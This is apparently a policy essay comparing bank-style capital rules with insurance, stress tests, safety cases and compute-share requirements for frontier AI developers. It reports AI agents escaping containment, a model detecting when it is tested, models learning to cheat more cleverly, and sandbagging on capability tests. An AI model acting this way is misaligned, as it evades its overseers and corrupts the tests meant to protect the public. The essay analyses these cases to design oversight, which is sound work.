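Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot for safety in frontier AI, but only if the law requires it. Ordinary policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves out many of the AI disasters that experts fear. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer, and would not let them use a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If Google could insure itself through such a subsidiary, no outsider would have reason to question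 its safety measures. He thinks a broader rule requiring perhaps $100 million of cover for everyday errors would achieve much less.

Trout works for a company that insures AI products, so he has an interest in the answer, but he makes a strong argument against copying bank capital requirements. He thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He attributes neglected safety more to overconfidence and the race for market share than to a limited ability to pay.

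A 1 percent yearly chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $200 million a year, which is small beside what a frontier developer spends on research. Insurance could have a larger effect. Trout expects insurers to charge more than 10 percent of the amount covered for a risk this new, or over $2 billion a year for $20 billion of cover. A developer that could halve its premium by protecting its models better would save at least $1 billion a year, which would matter even to managers who think a disaster will never happen.

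An insurer can offer that discount only if it knows which precautions work. Tomei and colleagues describe how owners of commercial buildings responded to higher premiums by improving their properties, such as by replacing roofs. Insurers can use long records of storm damage to estimate how much a new roof reduces losses. They have no such records for AI catastrophes, and Tomei and colleagues add that the inner workings of many AI systems are hard to examine. Insurers can also pay for a fire in one city with premiums from other cities, because fires in different cities rarely happen on the same day. But many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so one fault could bring claims from thousands of them at once.

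Trout replies that insurers have priced rare disasters reasonably well once they have thought about them, as with nuclear accidents. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long shutdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. AI falls between these cases. Experts have described many possible AI disasters in detail, but nobody knows how likely they are, and AI changes faster than nuclear plants do. A specialised insurer would probably improve developers' security and emergency planning well before it could price the risk accurately.

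### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil gives more weight than Trout to developers' limited ability to pay. He proposes combining compulsory insurance with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the insurance to pay only after an accident has used up the developer's own assets, so the developer keeps as much at stake as possible.

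Because a developer could not pay for the largest disasters, courts would add the punitive damages to its bill for smaller accidents that might have become such disasters. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and causes $50 million of damage before anyone stops it. If 1 in 100 such escapes would lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, the court would add 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, to the $50 million. A developer that expected this would have a strong reason to prevent even small escapes.

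The proposal's weak point is the figure of 1 in 100, because nobody has seen enough escapes to measure it. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the damages should be $100 million rather than $10 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so a legislature might have to change the law. Damages of $10 billion could bankrupt a smaller developer, so the proposal also needs compulsory insurance. And if the first serious accident is the disaster itself, there will have been no smaller one to punish. Even so, the idea is useful because it makes developers pay for a danger while they still can.

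### Harm that money cannot repair

When a bank's capital absorbs a loss, depositors get back exactly what they put in, but no payment can bring back someone killed in an AI-enabled attack. At the value of about $10 million per life that American agencies use, 100,000 deaths would come to $1 trillion, close to the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, which Trout estimates at about $1.1 trillion. A fund would be useless if people permanently lost control of AI systems or if everyone died.

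The article in Common Dreams concludes that only regulation in advance can deal with such harms, because insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards. It therefore calls for licences, independent tests before a model's release and legal authority to stop a dangerous activity. The article is clearly right about compensation, but financial assurance can also influence what a developer does before an accident, and the article's own proposal would make "insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms" a condition of the licence.

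Trout agrees that nobody can commercially insure against human extinction, but he argues that measures against smaller catastrophes should still reduce the largest risks, to the extent that the two are connected. An insurer that had to pay whenever a developer's AI agents broke into other companies' computers might require the developer to limit what its agents can access, record what they do and be able to shut them down quickly. These measures would also make it harder for a more capable system to escape human control. An insurer that covered only bad advice from chatbots would have no reason to require them. A drop in small accidents may also be weak evidence that a large one has become less likely, as with minor injuries on oil platforms.

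Trout has also suggested that the government insure risks that private companies won't, and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax on dangerous work, which the government could spend on safety. Collecting it in advance avoids having to seek payment after a disaster, but the government would still need a credible estimate of how dangerous each developer is.

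Insurers are also judgment-proof in a way, because their policies have limits. An insurer that owes at most $20 billion loses the same amount whether an accident causes $20 billion of damage or a thousand times as much. It has good reason to pay for measures that prevent the accident, but none to pay for an emergency plan that would only keep a $20 billion accident from growing, so regulators would have to require that plan.

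## Linking a safety share to tested risk

Where insurers have no reason to pay for an emergency plan, a regulator can test the plan and could make a developer's safety share depend on the result. The regulator can't test risk from the share alone, because the share can stay at 20 percent even after a disaster. It needs a measurement that gets worse as danger grows, and a law that sets a consequence for a bad result.

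### What a regulator could test

A stress test could examine four features of a developer. Its safeguards are the training and filters that stop people from using a model to do harm. Its containment barriers keep AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) inside the computers they have permission to use. Its incident response is what staff do when something goes wrong. Its safety margin is the gap between a model's measured capability and the level experts judge dangerous.

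| | Scenario | Quantity measured | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Fifty skilled outsiders spend two weeks trying to get dangerous instructions from a model | Hours of work per success | At least 1,000 |
| Containment | An agent has a hard task that would be easier if it broke out | Share of runs in which it gets out | None in 300 runs |
| Incident response | An agent escapes on a holiday weekend while the head of security is away | Time until staff shut it down | One hour |
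| Safety margin | Users add better tools, and the first tests turn out to have been too low | Points below the dangerous score on a capability test | Still above zero |

The pass marks are invented. None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, and the safety margin has no agreed unit either.

Fifty people working 80 hours each put in 4,000 hours, so the safeguards pass if the testers succeed at most four times, or once per 1,000 hours. But this average can understate the risk. If one tester finds a phrase that defeats the safeguards every time and posts it online, the next attacker needs a minute instead of 1,000 hours. A sensible test would also record whether a second person can repeat each success.

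If no agent escapes in 300 runs, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that agents escape in fewer than 1 run in 100. A developer that runs 10,000 such tasks a day could still have up to 100 escapes a day, so the pass mark has to depend on how much the developer uses its agents. The test scenario matters too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recounts that in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed that kind of cooperation.

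Response time is the easiest of these quantities to measure. If an escaped agent breaks into 10 computers an hour, staff who stop it within an hour have 10 to repair, while staff who return after a three-day weekend have 720. A surprise drill gives a more realistic result than a scheduled one.

The safety margin is the closest of the four to a bank's capital buffer. Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on a test of hacking skill, and a new model scores 45. The regulator adds 8 points for tools that users may attach after release and 5 for error in the test. The stressed score is 58, so the model passes with a margin of 2 points. A model that initially scored 48 would reach 61 and fail.

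Unlike bank equity of 2, a 2-point margin does not cover any known amount of harm. Experts could also reasonably put the dangerous score at 50 instead of 60, which would reverse the first result, or at 70, which would make it look comfortable.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, which makes the result less reliable. Testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Banks can also prepare for a scenario they know in advance by buying assets that do well in it, though this at least makes them safer in that scenario. Regulators can limit the problem in both industries by keeping some scenarios secret and changing them often.

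### Safety cases

No single test covers everything that could go wrong, so a developer also has to explain how the results fit together. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding agent to businesses and claims that the chance of a serious escape is below 2 percent a year. The developer expects the agent to try to leave its workspace 10 times a year. Tests suggest that containment fails in 1 attempt out of 100 and that staff fail to stop 1 escaped agent out of 10 in time. The expected number of serious escapes is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or about a 1 percent chance, so the claim seems to hold.

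An assessor would then look for what the calculation leaves out. If an agent that gets through containment can also switch off the monitoring, staff will not notice any escape in time, and the chance rises to about 10 percent. The agents that took over OpenAI's cluster suggest this worry is realistic. The safety case also needs to state when it stops applying. For example, if the developer later gives the agent unrestricted internet access, the old containment tests are no longer good evidence.

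Proof of spending would not be enough to show that a developer's model is safe. A developer that spends 30 percent of its budget on safety could fail to show this, while one that spends 5 percent could succeed because it sells a weak model for a narrow purpose.

A legal requirement to make a safety case would also keep a model off the market when the evidence is inconclusive. According to 80,000 Hours, testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. Under such a requirement, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra was safe enough before releasing it.

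The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes using safety cases to enforce a limit on risk. Several independent assessors, with the same access to a company as its employees, would estimate the danger of its planned work over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and could, for example, require each company to stay below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk, the chance of a catastrophe would reach 40 percent in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that 1 percent a month is enormously high by the standards of aviation, but in the example that figure comes from, assessors put the risk of full-speed development at 75 percent.

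The group considers such a limit its best proposal but also one of the hardest to carry out. Honest experts will disagree on estimates so far from past experience, and companies will press the assessors for low ones. The group also worries that a government could use the judgement involved to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on near-term risk may not encourage enough long-term safety research either, since a company can lower next month's risk without it.

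### Shares that move with risk

#### Minimums for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with simpler rules on compute because a limit on risk would take time to prepare. Developers might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

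The group wants strict rules of this kind to start roughly when companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, the group recommends a trial with a safety minimum of between 5 and 20 percent.

Once the rules are in force, the government would measure the capability of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum safety shares. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The minimums would therefore depend on capability, which is only part of what makes a model dangerous. Two developers with equally capable models would have the same minimum even if one was much better at containing its agents.

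The publication rule is the most original part of the plan, because the auditor does not have to separate safety research from capability research. The auditor mainly checks that the company has published the code and results. A company that used its safety compute to invent a faster training method would pay the whole cost and then have to give the method to its rivals. The rule also stops developers from secretly duplicating each other's safety research.

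Companies could withhold code approved for exemption in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design, and researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would have to ensure that any advance in capability still became public. A company could also donate its safety compute to outside nonprofits. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raise it only once the arrangement seemed to produce safety progress.

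Publication discourages cheating better than it encourages good work. A company could comply by publishing weak research that helps nobody. It might also keep its best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to the models it sells.

A developer could also evade the minimum for customers by selling compute to a friendly company that used it to generate training data and sold the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on their customers' data. Auditors working inside the companies would check that developers followed both rules, though the group thinks whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

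In the group's own modelling, most of the extra time gained from constant percentages comes while AI models are still relatively weak. A slowdown is more useful later, when models are more dangerous and can do more of the safety research. Constant percentages also give a company no particular reason to withdraw a model that it catches misbehaving.

#### A cap on capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a companion proposal from November 2026, caps the dangerous activity instead of setting a minimum for safety. Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate it with a developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for customers and 4 percent for other research, which includes safety. The rest is used for filters against misuse or is idle. Reallocation cuts capability research to 19 percent and raises the share for customers to 51 percent and other research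 to 11 percent.

In this example the safety share nearly triples, but a developer could meet the ceiling without raising the safety share by giving all the freed compute to customers. If safety research works poorly, little is lost, because the ceiling still delays more dangerous models. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent ceiling from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

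To enforce the ceiling, companies would record the chip-hours, user and purpose of every computing job, publish totals, and have an independent auditor verify them. In the website version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic audit. They think stronger measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a developer under a 15 percent ceiling could be using 21 percent for capability research.

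A minimum safety share needs the same records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any limit on inputs by doing the forbidden work on computers nobody monitors. Suppose a developer reports 100 units of compute, 25 of them for safety, and hides another 40 that it uses for other work. Its reported safety share is 25 percent, but its real share is 25 out of 140, or about 18 percent.

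#### If-then rules

An if-then rule takes effect only when a measurement crosses a threshold. IFP wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. Once research reached that point, the government would encourage companies to move people and compute toward customers, new applications, safety research or defences for society. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's office for testing AI, would write the guidelines.

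IFP's plan sets no fixed share for safety, and crossing the threshold would only lead to "consideration" of a reallocation. Officials could therefore avoid an expensive response to a false alarm, but a company would also have time to argue that any alarm was false. Bank rules leave less room for such arguments because a bank's capital ratio determines the limits on its dividends.

A more definite proposal, posted on a forum by one individual, would require a developer to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety once a model reached a set capability score. A developer just below that score would have good reason to keep its measured score there, for instance by training its model to do badly on the test. A share that rose by one percentage point for each point of capability would weaken this incentive, because each point would add little to the requirement.

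AI companies already have their own if-then rules. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes company policies that require stronger security once a model's capabilities cross a set threshold. Painter works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Companies write these policies themselves, so they can also weaken them. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's policy has since 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable.

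### A ladder of consequences

A law could combine a safety share with tests, as prompt corrective action combines capital ratios with limits on a bank. For example, a developer with a research budget of $10 billion and a base share of 20 percent would have a base safety requirement of $2 billion.

- If it passes every test, it keeps the 20 percent share and takes new tests the next year.
- If it fails one, its share rises to 30 percent, and it has a day to cut use of the affected model by 90 percent.
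- If it fails again six months later, it must stop training more capable models until it passes.

With its budget unchanged, the developer's safety spending rises from $2 billion to $3 billion after the first failure.

Suppose the developer failed because a fault in its containment would cause one serious incident a month if its agents stayed in full use. With no response, it could expect 12 incidents in a year. The table assumes that a repair takes six months and ends the incidents, after which the agents return to full use.

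| Response | Incidents if the spending leads to a repair | Incidents if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Higher share only | 6 | 12 |
| Higher share and restricted use | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The restriction reduces the danger from the first day, even if the research fails. The extra spending has no effect for six months and then helps only if somebody finds and repairs the fault. New capital protects a bank as soon as it arrives, but the developer's extra $1 billion pays only for an attempt at a repair.

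Whether the attempt succeeds depends on the fault. Engineers might close a gap in a firewall within a week for very little money, and spending the other $999 million would not improve the test result. A model that cheats or deceives people may be much harder to correct. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and was until recently head of safety at CAISI, warns in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. He adds that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

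The restriction also gives the developer a reason to pay for the repair. If it loses $20 million for each day of restricted use, it should be willing to spend up to $1.8 billion to finish 90 days sooner. The higher share may therefore add little in an emergency. Spending requirements seem more useful for long-term research that doesn't improve test results, which supports combining a steady base share with restrictions that depend on tests.

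The restriction has to cover the company's own use of the model. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a ban on sales would not have stopped them. The last step of the ladder, a halt in training, is also insufficient on its own, because it leaves existing models as dangerous as before. In the example, the developer would still expect 0.1 incidents a month. If that is too many, the regulator has to order the developer to shut the model down.

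American officials would also ask how much each step would reduce their country's lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. When an American developer holds back a release, its Chinese rivals also lose a model to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. A halt in training would presumably shrink the lead more than restricted use would, which is a reason to reserve it for a second failure.

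### Objections

#### Disputed thresholds

Every step of the ladder needs a pass mark, and critics doubt that anyone can choose good ones. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what slowing AI would mean in practice. The choice of measure is also unsettled. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*. But two models with the same perplexity after initial training can differ considerably in capability once their developers have trained them further and given them tools.

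This objection is strongest against capability thresholds. Experts may disagree about whether a hacking score of 60 is dangerous, but they can usually agree on whether an agent escaped its test environment. A law could use capability scores to decide which models need testing and reserve automatic penalties for failures that outsiders can observe.

Thresholds can also help people who disagree about AI to compromise, which is what IFP hopes to achieve. Someone who doubts that AI will ever speed up AI research can accept a rule that applies only if it does, because on that view the rule will never take effect. Thresholds will go out of date, so LawAI recommends that legislators name a body to revise them regularly and give it the information and expertise to do so.

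#### Reasons to hide a failure

If failing a test costs money, a developer has an incentive not to find its own faults. A developer that looks hard for faults may report more failures than a careless rival, just as attentive nurses recorded more bedsores. If a failure would cost $500 million and a developer that hides it has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $2.5 billion for reporting it to be cheaper on average. If outside inspectors raise the chance to 80 percent, the penalty only has to exceed $625 million.

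Inspectors therefore reduce the need for huge fines. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch a developer that deliberately makes its model underperform on a test. The auditors would train the model further on the tested task and check the company's records for evidence of this.

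But auditors need access inside the company. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post noted that METR has worked inside Anthropic only with the company's permission, while bank examiners have a legal right to enter. A company could withdraw that permission just when an audit was about to stop a training run. State law does not solve this problem, since IFP finds that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

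#### Regulators without the skill to judge

The usefulness of a safety case depends on who reviews it, and CAISI is small. ChinaTalk puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, while IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year and has called for 184 staff. ChinaTalk also notes that everyone relies heavily on METR, whose assessors could not examine every developer at once.

According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act would give the government an emergency power to shut models down but would not set a level of catastrophic risk that developers must stay below. It would also leave enforcement to a new official in the Commerce Department and exclude CAISI. An official who can stop a model but has no risk limit to apply and no technical staff may hesitate too long or act on weak evidence.

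Simple rules on compute suit a weak regulator better. An auditor can count chip-hours without judging whether an argument about containment is sound, and the AI Futures Project notes that corruption is easier to detect when a rule is a number. However, compute is less closely tied to danger. Containment tests and surprise drills are a middle option, because they measure something relevant to danger and an outside contractor can run them without estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

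Time may limit how much of this a regulator can attempt. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including the time to pass a law, fund an agency and write detailed regulations. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Congress might well impose a pause that quickly, but training a staff of assessors would take longer.
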